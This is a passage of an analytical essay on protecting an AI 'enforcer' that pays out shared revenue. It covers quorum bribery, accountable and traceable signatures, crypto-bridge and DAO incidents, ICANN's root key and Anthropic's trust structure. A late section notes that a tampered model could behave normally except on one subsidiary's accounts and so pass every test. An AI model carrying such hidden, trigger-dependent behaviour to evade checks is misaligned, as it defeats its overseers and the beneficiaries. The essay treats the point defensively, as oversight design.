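The holders could also make a contract that penalises anyone who signs a cut. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose in legislatures. Each key holder could deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they sign. The forfeited money should go to the beneficiaries, because if it went to the holders who refused, nobody would receive it if all nine signed.

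Another remedy is to let the committee switch to requiring unanimity after it hears the offer. If any single holder can demand unanimity, the company must compensate all nine, for a total of about $90 million, which is everything it would save. If all nine must agree to the switch, the company can pay one holder about $10 million to block it. The vote on switching has to be secret, or the company can bribe holders in that vote too. But a right to demand unanimity also gives every holder a veto over repairs.

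Competition from other bidders can also end the nearly free bribe. But Dal Bó finds that it can still work if entering the contest costs even a little, and millions of people would struggle to organise a counter-offer.

Real key holders might well report the company instead of calculating their best response, but the model is still a reason not to assume that nine people are harder to bribe than one. If a single person held the only key and stood to lose the full $90 million, the company would have to pay that person more than $90 million.

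### Threats, appointments and shared control

Dal Bó assumes that the briber can't take money from voters, but a government can. Suppose signing costs each holder at most $10 million, and a government threatens to fine any holder who refuses $11 million. All nine sign, and the government never has to impose a fine. The threat works even under a 9-of-9 rule, which makes bribery expensive. Holders therefore need protection from threats as well as bribes, and the simplest protection is to choose holders whom no single government can fine or arrest.

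Pressure can also be indirect. Dal Bó observes that a government can win over legislators by funding projects for their voters, who then forgive them for the vote. An AI company could do something similar by endowing a university that appoints one of the key holders. The holder would then face less of the criticism for signing that makes holders hard to win over.

Control over appointments can make bribes unnecessary. If holders serve nine-year terms and one seat becomes vacant each year, whoever fills the vacancies has a blocking minority after four years and a quorum after six. If holders can serve again, those who want another term also have a reason to please whoever decides on reappointments. Limiting holders to one term removes that incentive, although a holder about to leave may hope for a job at the company.

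The nine holders may also answer to far fewer than nine organizations. Suppose four holders live under one government and two others work for the same university. If the government and the university can each tell their people what to sign, the company has to persuade only those two institutions. If seven holders approve orders with software from the same supplier, an attacker who controls that software could get their signatures without corrupting any of them, by showing them a harmless repair while they signed a cut in the payments.

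A useful check is to list everyone who could direct or deceive each holder and find the smallest number of them who together reach six keys. In this example that number is one, because the software supplier can reach six keys alone. Using several suppliers raises the minimum to two, and moving one holder out of the first country raises it further.

### Signatures that identify the signers

Cryptographers have looked for ways to make collusion riskier by exposing the people involved. The simplest method is an *accountable threshold signature*, which identifies the holders who produced it. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, require that one quorum can't produce a signature that identifies another quorum as the signers. The multi-signature rule, with nine separate keys, already meets this requirement. Adding the signers' names to an ordinary threshold signature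 doesn't meet it, because six dishonest holders could sign a message that names a different six.

Accountable signatures cover a full quorum, but they don't show whether a thief had stolen a key or the company had threatened its owner.

All these schemes have been vulnerable to gradual theft, a known weakness of multi-signatures. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, solve it with two layers of keys. In each period the holders create new accountable keys, and all nine use a second, permanent key to certify them. The devices need to store only the permanent public key. But any one holder can prevent an update by refusing to take part, and anyone who steals six holders' keys within the same period can keep signing in later periods, because the devices can't tell when a signature was made.

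Signatures identify people who sign orders, but not people who secretly sell their shares of a decryption key, such as the key to the enforcer's encrypted weights. Other methods are meant to address this problem.

### Catching people who sell their shares

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, describes a buyer who advertises online for shares of a secret and offers each server $100. The buyer's program removes anything that could identify the seller. One server owner, Bob, sees no more reason to refuse than a bribed voter does, because he thinks his share is useless if nobody else sells, and if many others sell, he may as well take the $100.

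*Traceable secret sharing* gives him one. Each share contains a part that the dealer doesn't know, which prevents the dealer from framing an honest holder. Another part carries a secret of the dealer's, which helps to trace a leak. Investigators who obtain the buyer's program and the submitted shares may be able to prove in court that a particular holder sold theirs. They might get this evidence by arresting the buyer or by posing as one.

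The method can expose six holders who sell their shares separately, but it doesn't work if they pool their shares first. They can then rebuild the secret and sell that, and nothing in the secret identifies who sold it. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) excludes such groups for the same reason.

Later work has improved tracing when fewer holders than the threshold are corrupt. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that sellers could easily evade all the earlier schemes, and proposed stronger ones. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) lets outsiders check that the dealer distributed the shares correctly, and its prototype took between a quarter of a second and 78 seconds to trace leaks among 32 to 256 holders. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) also assumes fewer corrupt holders than the threshold.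 For a 6-of-9 key, these schemes can help catch five holders who advertise for a sixth, but not six who have already found each other.

*Threshold traitor tracing* can work even against a full quorum. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, six or more holders build a program that decrypts messages and sell it. If a whistleblower gives the program to investigators, they can test it with specially prepared messages and identify at least one of its makers. Tracing fails if the holders keep the program and decrypt messages for customers themselves, because they can shut down as soon as a message looks suspicious.

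Two newer papers address how many sellers tracing can catch. In *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited*, Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026) found that existing methods fail if the buyer is also a key holder, and they propose identifying several sellers instead of one. According to Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, catching nearly the whole quorum with existing techniques requires encrypted messages whose size grows with the threshold, which should be manageable for a threshold of six.

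Traitor tracing is still a poor fit for the enforcer's weights. It suits cases where a buyer wants to decrypt a stream of new messages, but the company needs to decrypt the weights only once. Six holders can do that themselves and hand over the decrypted weights, so there is no program to trace.

### Paying holders to inform on each other

Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, try to make members of a full quorum distrust one another. The scheme works like this:

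1. Each holder deposits money with a judge, which can be a program on a blockchain.
2. The dealer splits the secret in such a way that rebuilding it takes a huge number of hash calculations.
3. If holders rebuild it before the permitted time, whoever did the calculations has a record that proves the others took part.
4. That person can send the proof to the judge, which confiscates a colluder's deposit and might give part of it to the informer.

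The holders could try to avoid creating such a record by spreading the calculations across their computers, so that nobody sees the whole. The scheme assumes that this would be far too slow for so many hashes. The scheme also protects each honest holder, because even the dealer and all the other holders together can't fabricate a proof against that holder.

Suppose each of six colluders has deposited $50 million, and an informer receives half of the other five deposits, or $125 million. Anyone able to inform would want more than that to stay silent. But the colluders can send all their shares to one leader, who does the calculations and is the only person with proof. The theorem guarantees only that somebody can inform, and the colluders would naturally choose a leader loyal to the company, who may not want to.

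Dziembowski and colleagues also exclude the case in which one party controls six holders, because nobody would be in a position to betray that party. The scheme therefore offers no protection against a government that commands six holders or a company that appointed them. The proof becomes meaningless once the holders legitimately rebuild the secret, so the enforcer would need a new secret after every authorised restart.

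The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Whom it can expose | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable signatures | Any quorum that signs an order | Keys that match real, willing people |
| Traceable secret sharing | Separate sellers, or groups of up to five | Getting hold of the buyer's program, and in the original scheme the shares too |
| Threshold traitor tracing | Six or more who sell a decryption program | A whistleblower, and usually a buyer from outside |
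| Secret sharing with snitching | Six or more who rebuild a secret early | An informer, an honest judge, and nobody who controls six holders |

### Should the public know who signed?

Naming the signers lets the public punish them, but it also shows the company whom to pay. Dal Bó compares secret and public votes, and the same reasoning applies to the nine holders. Suppose each holder loses $10 million if the promise is broken and values their position at $5 million. If votes are secret, the company can pay only for the result, and the public will replace all nine holders if the payments fall. The company must therefore offer six of them $15 million each, or $90 million in total. If votes are public, the company can use decisive-vote bribes and needs only about $35 million, because seven holders want compensation only for their lost positions.

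Once the position is worth more than $60 million to each holder, the two prices are the same. Dal Bó then favours public votes, because voters can remove corrupt representatives and keep honest ones, so the committee improves over time. That argument is weaker for an enforcer, because six corrupt holders might use their first order to abolish the procedure for replacing them, whereas a legislature that passes a bad law still faces another election.

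Although this seems to favour threshold signatures that hide who signed, visible signatures still look like the better default, provided that a holder who signs a cut faces serious personal consequences. Hidden signatures protect secrecy much less well than a polling booth does. The coordinator sees who takes part, and the company might run the coordinator's server. A holder can also let the company watch them sign, or hand over their share, which is more useful to the company than any receipt. Only the public would then not know who signed.

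Boneh and Komlo offer a compromise in which the signature contains an encrypted record of who signed and a proof that the record is genuine. Only someone with a separate tracing key can read the record. A court could hold that key and use it after a suspicious change. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* objects that this relies on an honest tracer, and proposes a decentralised version. Boneh and Komlo also allow several parties to share the tracing key. Those parties shouldn't be the same nine holders, because six of them could then refuse to identify themselves.

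### Who would punish a winning quorum?

All these deterrents work only if someone is willing and able to act on the evidence. If the nine holders also control the deposits, six of them can sign one order to cut the payments and another to refund themselves. Dziembowski and colleagues assume that the judge is always honest. In practice, someone else would have to hold the deposits. The company would then have to win over that person too, which makes the promise harder to break but leaves the question of whether whoever controls the deposits can be trusted.

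The law might not help the beneficiaries either. If the rules allow six holders to change the payments, six who sign a cut have followed the rules. The beneficiaries could have trouble winning in court unless the original agreement makes any cut a breach, however many holders approve it, and gives the beneficiaries the right to sue.

Deposits also have to be large enough to deter collusion. If six holders could share $1.8 billion over 20 years, each would gain $300 million, and few people could deposit that much. It may be easier to reduce what a quorum can gain. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* does this for digital wills. Registrars who pooled their shares could read the wills in the older design, but in the new one they obtain only a secret that is useless by itself.

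An enforcer's designers could similarly let six signatures change the payments for only one year, after which the original rate would return unless the holders signed again. Each holder could then gain at most $15 million before the company needed their signature again, and a deposit of that size is much easier to raise. But this would work only if the six couldn't change the rule that restores the original rate, since otherwise they would remove it first.

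## What happened in systems already run by key quorums

Cryptocurrency networks have used key quorums to guard large sums for years, so they offer the closest practical evidence of how an enforcer's key holders might behave. Most run on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. People who own a network's tokens can often vote on its rules, and a group that governs itself this way is called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

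### Ronin: nine keys, one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and the Ethereum network over a "bridge", which held their deposits. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, the computers that check and sign transactions. On 23 March 2022 thieves withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million digital dollars, a loss that Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts at $625 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

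Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the thieves reached all four after compromising one employee. They got their fifth signature from a validator run by a separate organisation, Axie DAO. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021, when the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

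Suppose thieves have a 0.2 chance of getting into any one organisation, independently of the others. Their chance of reaching a quorum then depends heavily on who runs the validators:

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves reach a quorum |
|---|---|
| Five of nine, run by nine organisations | 2.0% |
| Five of nine, one company runs four | 13% |
| Five of nine, one company runs four and can sign for a fifth | 20% |
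| Eight of nine, one company runs four | 0.1% |

With the forgotten permission in place, the 5-of-9 rule protected the money no better than Sky Mavis's own security did.

*Back to Building*, Ronin's review of the theft, attributes it to the small number of validators. Sky Mavis planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. That explanation seems incomplete, because a network of 100 validators would have much the same weakness if 44 of them were in one company's systems. Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so any two validators could hold up every withdrawal.

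The theft was visible on a public ledger from the start, but Sky Mavis noticed it only six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no system for tracking large withdrawals.

An enforcer's key holders could easily repeat the Axie DAO mistake. One of them might let the AI company's engineers sign routine fixes during a busy month and forget to end the arrangement. Such permissions should expire automatically, and someone outside the company should keep a list of them.

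### Bybit: signers who saw the wrong screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, again to the Lazarus Group. It kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer, but the request they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet, as NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains.

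The signers were genuine, and nobody had bribed or threatened them, but their screens showed false information. An interim investigation, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, traced the attack to a computer at the wallet software's supplier. Requiring a fourth or fifth approval would probably not have helped if the extra signers had used the same software. The signers also had separate hardware devices that could show what they were signing, but an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved the request without checking the full details on those devices.

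The approvals needed for an ordinary transfer were also enough to hand over the whole wallet. A timelock on changes of control, but not on transfers, might have given somebody time to notice before the handover took effect. An enforcer's designers face the same choice, since signers can receive both a correction to one payment and a new list of key holders as files to sign.

### Steem: voting with other people's tokens

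Steem is a blockchain for blogging. Twenty "witnesses" run it and choose its software. Token holders elect the witnesses, and those who lock up more tokens get more votes. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival network Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website, and with it a large holding of tokens. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the holding at 30 percent of the supply, though other reports say about 20 percent. Steemit had promised users that it would spend these tokens on developing the network and would not vote with them. The witnesses doubted that Sun would keep this promise, so they installed software that blocked votes cast with the tokens.

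A week later, Sun's side regained control of the network. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that Tron and Steemit used tokens held by Binance, Huobi, Poloniex and other exchanges to reverse the change and replace the witnesses with 20 of their own. Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, while Sun defended the takeover, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020).

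The tokens belonged largely to the exchanges' customers, who had deposited them to trade or for safekeeping. The exchanges could therefore decide an election with little of their own at stake. Something similar could happen if an AI company's shareholders elected some of the enforcer's key holders, because banks and fund managers often vote with shares they hold for other people.

Neither side behaved particularly well. Sun ignored a promise that had come with the tokens, but the witnesses disabled tokens he had bought legally, before he had used them against the witnesses. Many users left within weeks for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that issued no new tokens for Steemit's holding. They had this remedy because anyone can copy a public ledger. It would not help the beneficiaries of an AI company's promise in the same way, because copying the enforcer would give them no claim on the company's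 revenue.

Attackers can also buy votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) cites a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attackers bought enough tokens on the open market to vote themselves the DAO's money. *SoK* describes an attacker who bought just 4 percent of Yuan Finance's tokens in 2021 and used them to pass a proposal that handed over control of its voting system. The attacker could then create almost unlimited new tokens.

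One defence is to make voters lock up their tokens for a time, so that they cannot vote and then sell immediately. Steem already required this, but exchanges still voted with their customers' tokens, and the customers bore most of the inconvenience of the lock-up. If an enforcer's seats cannot be sold, nobody can buy them on the open market, although a company can still try to influence the people who hold them.

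### Ethereum after the DAO theft

Some quorums have broken their own network's rules for reasons that most people thought were good. The best-known case began with an investment fund called The DAO, which raised about $150 million in ether in the spring of 2016. Its investors were to control the money by voting, and its code would carry out their decisions. In June an attacker used a flaw in that code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into an account that nobody could withdraw it from for about a month.

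Ethereum had no court, committee or formal quorum with authority to take the money back. Its developers instead wrote a new version of the network's software that moved the ether to a refund account, and in July most of the network adopted it. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 percent of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only around 5 percent of all ether. The outcome depended on which software people chose to run. Those who objected continued to run the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

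### Sui's vote to recover stolen funds

On 22 May 2025 thieves took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators quickly froze $162 million of it. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) then set out a vote on moving the frozen money without the thieves' signatures. Validators voted in proportion to the tokens they and their supporters had staked. The proposal would pass if votes of yes or no represented more than half of the total stake, and yes outweighed no. In principle, validators with a little over a quarter of the stake could have passed it.

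Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes. The Defiant's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that fewer than 1 percent voted against, and that the vote ended after two of its seven planned days. The Sui Foundation kept its own stake out of the vote to stay neutral.

The upgrade let a designated address act as the thieves' accounts for only two specified transactions, but voters had to decide on it before anyone had published them.

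The money then went to a wallet that required four of six keys to make a payment. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec each held two keys, so any two of them could approve a payment. The plan was for Cetus to propose payments and OtterSec to check them, with the Foundation signing only if another signer couldn't. But Cetus and the Foundation, which was also lending Cetus money for the recovery, had enough keys to pay out without OtterSec.

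### Arbitrum's emergency council

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum. Holders of its ARB token govern it through a DAO, and they elect a twelve-member Security Council. Any nine members acting together can change the network's core software immediately, without waiting for a vote.

They used this power in April 2026, after thieves had taken $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) describes how the council froze 30,766 of the stolen ether. It didn't have the key to the account that held them. Its own report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how it managed without one:

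1. It changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate the sender of a transaction.
2. It used the function to send an order that appeared to come from the thieves' account and moved the ether to a frozen address.
3. It restored the original contract.

All three steps happened in one indivisible operation. On 30 October the council did the same with money stolen from Binance. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), the council froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB.

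The council took at least two other emergency actions in 2026, and neither took anyone's money. In May it fixed a flaw that would have let anyone disable the DAO's ability to pass upgrades. The fix took about 66 hours from the first warning, according to the council's report, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). An attack would have had to wait seven days in a queue, which gave the council enough time to fix the flaw. In October it stopped people from activating new programs written for Stylus, one of Arbitrum's programming systems, out of concern about AI-assisted attacks, but existing programs kept running (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*).

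Releasing frozen money takes much longer than freezing it. In May the DAO voted, with 90.96 percent in favor, to release the Kelp ether to a fund for the victims. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court Imposed Restraining Order* reported that another 35 days of votes and waiting periods remained before any of the ether could move.

By then, families with unpaid American judgments against North Korea had gone to court. They argued that the ether had briefly belonged to North Korean hackers, which would make it available to pay their claims. Their lawyer served a court order on the DAO by posting it in the DAO's online forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, pasted in the full text). The order restricted the DAO from moving the money, regardless of how its members had voted (The Block, *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, 2026).

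Binance's request to get its money back shows how much key holders now worry about such claims. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance companies offered unlimited cover for the legal costs of the council's members and others. An enforcer's key holders would want similar protection, and if the AI company provided it, it would gain some influence over them.

The DAO's quorum for this vote was half the ARB that holders had made available for voting, with a minimum of 150 million. At early November's price of about 16 cents, 150 million ARB would cost roughly $24 million, although a buyer would push up the price and other holders could still vote no. The frozen ARB came to almost half that minimum. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour by 2 December, two days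 before the vote was due to close. A delay of at least 18 days would follow. A court in Abu Dhabi had also issued an injunction in November.

### Good decisions, or proof that the rules never bound anyone?

Defenders of these interventions can argue that without them, a thief would have kept other people's money in each case. Arbitrum's ordinary procedure takes about seven weeks, and a thief can move stolen ether in minutes. In the discussion under the council's April report, one member contrasted the council with the lending service Aave, whose slower voting couldn't adjust its settings in time during the same crisis. The council acted openly and left the final decision about the money to a much larger group. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* on an earlier repair, in 2024, notes that Arbitrum's constitution requires the council to justify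 each emergency action.

Critics care more about what the council could have done than what it did. Robby Greenfield, who praised the April freeze in the same discussion, pointed out that the power to impersonate any account can be used for more than recovering stolen money. The change that sent the ether to a frozen address could have sent it to any other address. The DAO gets to make the final decision only because nine council members chose to let it.

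Arbitrum's 2023 constitution reserves emergency action for true security emergencies, such as a critical flaw in the network itself. The repair in May fits that description well. The two freezes fit less well, because the thefts had happened elsewhere and Arbitrum was working normally. Several people in the April discussion asked the council to publish its criteria. The council nevertheless carried out the second freeze six months later, which suggests that the first had become a precedent.

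Ethereum's users had set aside the rules once, after a theft that threatened the whole network, but that precedent did not lead them to do it again for a smaller group's misfortune. In November 2017 an accident locked more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity. The owners had done nothing wrong, and another change to Ethereum's software could have recovered their ether. Voters in a 2018 poll narrowly rejected the change, and developers never adopted it.

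The rules bound every individual, including thieves who held valid keys, and they bound the majority most of the time, but they did not bind a sufficiently determined majority. This helps the beneficiaries if a thief takes over the enforcer and redirects their payments, because six key holders could undo the change.

The payments are at risk if the company can find a popular reason to stop them. The losers in the Ethereum, Sui and Arbitrum cases were thieves, and few people defended them. A company in a recession could argue that 20,000 people would lose their jobs if it kept paying, or that a rival country would win the AI race unless the money went into data centres. Some key holders might sincerely agree. The company wouldn't need to bribe or threaten them, as in the previous section, and penalties for corruption wouldn't deter them if they believed they were doing the right thing.

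### ICANN's root key

The internet's root key has had a much quieter history. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the translations are genuine. The chain of signatures starts from a single key, which ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, has guarded since 2010.

ICANN keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. About four times a year, its staff meet a group of outside volunteers at one of the sites for a ceremony. During the ceremony, a device uses the root key to sign the working keys for a coming three-month period.

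Each site has seven volunteers, called crypto officers, and at least three must take part before the device can sign. Their access cards stay in deposit boxes inside a safe at the site, and each officer takes home the metal key to one box. Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares. If ICANN lost the devices at both sites, any five of these seven volunteers could help restore the root key from an encrypted backup.

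ICANN's 3-of-7 rule favours availability over protection against corrupt officers. With the same invented probabilities as before, absences would block a ceremony only 0.5 percent of the time, but at least three of the seven officers would be corrupt 15 percent of the time. ICANN can accept that risk because three officers can do nothing without several employees to let them into the building and open the safes. Everyone follows a published script while auditors watch and cameras stream the event live, and ICANN publishes the recordings and logs afterwards. The arrangement also survives the loss of a few cards, unlike the IACR's 3-of-3 election key.

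ICANN keeps a lot of power because it owns the devices, runs the buildings, selects the volunteer officers and writes the script. The officers confirm that the ceremony followed the script, but they don't decide what goes into the root of the domain name system.

Two incidents in 2020 made ICANN's position clearer. In February a safe at the California site would not open, and a locksmith had to drill into it, which delayed the ceremony by several days. In April the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Several of them posted their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes and held the ceremony while the volunteers watched by video. The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of three, in case nobody could travel later in the year.

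These were sensible decisions, taken in public and with the officers' agreement. But for one day ICANN's employees had everything they needed to use the key, and the drilled safe suggests that the boxes would not stop a determined host. The root key is safe from ICANN mainly because misuse would be hard to hide and would gain ICANN very little. Network operators choose to trust the key and could replace it if ICANN abused it.

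ICANN's record is good evidence that volunteers can keep up a careful routine for more than 15 years, and that a public script and live video are worth copying. But an AI company under a revenue-sharing promise has a much stronger motive than ICANN to bypass the volunteers. The record provides little evidence about whether three volunteers could restrain a host that saved $90 million a year by bypassing them.

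### Why a changed model is harder to notice

Most of these systems protect money, and the root key protects signatures that anyone can check. The Ronin theft left an empty account and a public record of where the money had gone, yet the company took six days to notice. Tampering with an AI enforcer could be harder to notice, because the enforcer might keep paying every quarter. If it missed 3 percent of the revenue, the beneficiaries would receive $87.3 million instead of $90 million, and the difference could pass for an ordinary accounting disagreement.

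Comparing hashes would catch an unauthorised change to the model weights if someone could check what was running. It wouldn't help with an update that six holders had approved, because an update is supposed to change the hash. Bybit's signers could have discovered the deception by reading the details on their devices, but nobody can read billions of model weights that way, so the holders would have to rely on tests. A model that behaved normally except when processing the accounts of one subsidiary might pass them all.

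Theft of the enforcer is also harder to notice than theft of ether, which disappears from the owner's account, because a thief can copy the enforcer without removing the original.

Repair also depended on good records. Ethereum and Sui could return the money because their ledgers showed exactly who had owned it before the theft. If an enforcer had undercounted a company's revenue for ten years, somebody would have to work out what the company owed by reconstructing its accounts, mostly from records the company had written itself.

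The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because thefts and rescues make the news while thousands of shared wallets that work as intended do not. These cases therefore show how quorums fail, but not how often. Bybit and Ronin faced outsiders who had to break in, whereas the AI company already owns the building, employs the engineers and can wait for a better opportunity.

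## Boards and trusts as custodians of AI companies

Companies can already require several people's consent for a decision by putting it to a vote of the board of directors. If a board of nine needs six votes to change the enforcer, any of 84 groups of six directors can approve a change, the same number as with a 6-of-9 key. But the chip accepts an update once six key holders sign it, whereas a board that approves an update still needs an engineer to install it, and an engineer with the password can install one that the board has rejected.

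| | Key quorum | Board or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out a decision? | A device that checks signatures | Employees |
| What if the custodians refuse a change? | The device rejects it | Staff might make it anyway |
| Can anyone examine the reasons? | The device can't | A court can |
| Can anyone undo a corrupt decision? | Usually only another quorum | A court can, if somebody sues |
| What if a custodian disappears? | The key may be lost | The others appoint a successor |

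### What a court can do

Directors owe legal duties, so a judge can ask why they voted as they did and cancel a vote obtained through bribery or false information. If a board had approved the Bybit transfer after reading a false briefing, a court could have voided the approval, but that would not have recovered the money from North Korea.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Courts review that balance only when someone sues, and under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only stockholders can sue over it, not members of the public. In a listed company, they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's initial public offering price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares.

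The duty is also loose. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, explains the purpose of the legal form with the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. The form therefore protects directors who want to put the public first but does little to make the others do so.

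A trust can be stricter. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A *purpose trust* serves a goal instead, so its founding document has to say who may enforce it. Anthropic's trust is of this kind. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised the company, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the right of enforcement belongs to Anthropic itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. This would be a poor arrangement for a promise to share revenue, because the company and its stockholders save money when the trustees fail to act. The beneficiaries would be safer with a trust that named them, or a contract that let them sue.

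### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic, the law allowed its directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them answer to the public. The trust was meant to make them more accountable by letting people with no financial stake in the company choose some of the directors.

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a second special arrangement, which would give its founders control of most votes, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The company went public two months later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

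| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
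| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects four. One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If the trust could not get it, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three elected through the founders' share.

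New stock does not dilute the founders' share of the general vote. Based on figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and would still have 50.1 percent of the general vote afterwards.

Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders decide how the founders' share votes. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. On a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if a founder abstains or has left. Suppose six founders split three against three, and 70 percent of the Class A votes are in favour. Then 70 percent of the founders' share also counts in favour and the motion passes, so public investors,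 who otherwise can't change the outcome, would have decided it.

The number of votes needed for a majority falls as founders leave, from three when five remain to two when three remain. The share disappears when fewer than three have remained for 90 days, so at some point two people could control most of the general vote. A 6-of-9 key has the opposite weakness, since it still requires six keys after holders lose theirs.

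Once the share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once commonly used this system to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election.

### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus in November 2026. Zinner reports that the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

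Formally, this keeps the company from controlling appointments, but it also means that a trustee who displeases the others may soon lose the seat. The company learns of appointments in advance through a committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent, but KSL explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust, a single outside body, controls its board.

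*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the last vacancy arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move may have been entirely proper, but the hope of a job at the company can sway trustees as well as key holders. A waiting period of several years would weaken that hope.

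Trustees also have to use the seats they control. The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April as one of its choices, and Jay Kreps, another of its choices, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from 7 October, found Kreps's seat still empty. The trust's directors could therefore have been a majority for at most seven weeks, and the trust then went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to. With the seat empty, the board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties.

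Even if the trustees chose every director, they would not directly control the AI models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, who supervise the executives, who instruct the staff. loops found that the trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. That notice is useful to a custodian, but to stop the transfer, the trustees would have to persuade their directors, who would then have to persuade the executives and staff.

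### Who can overrule the trust

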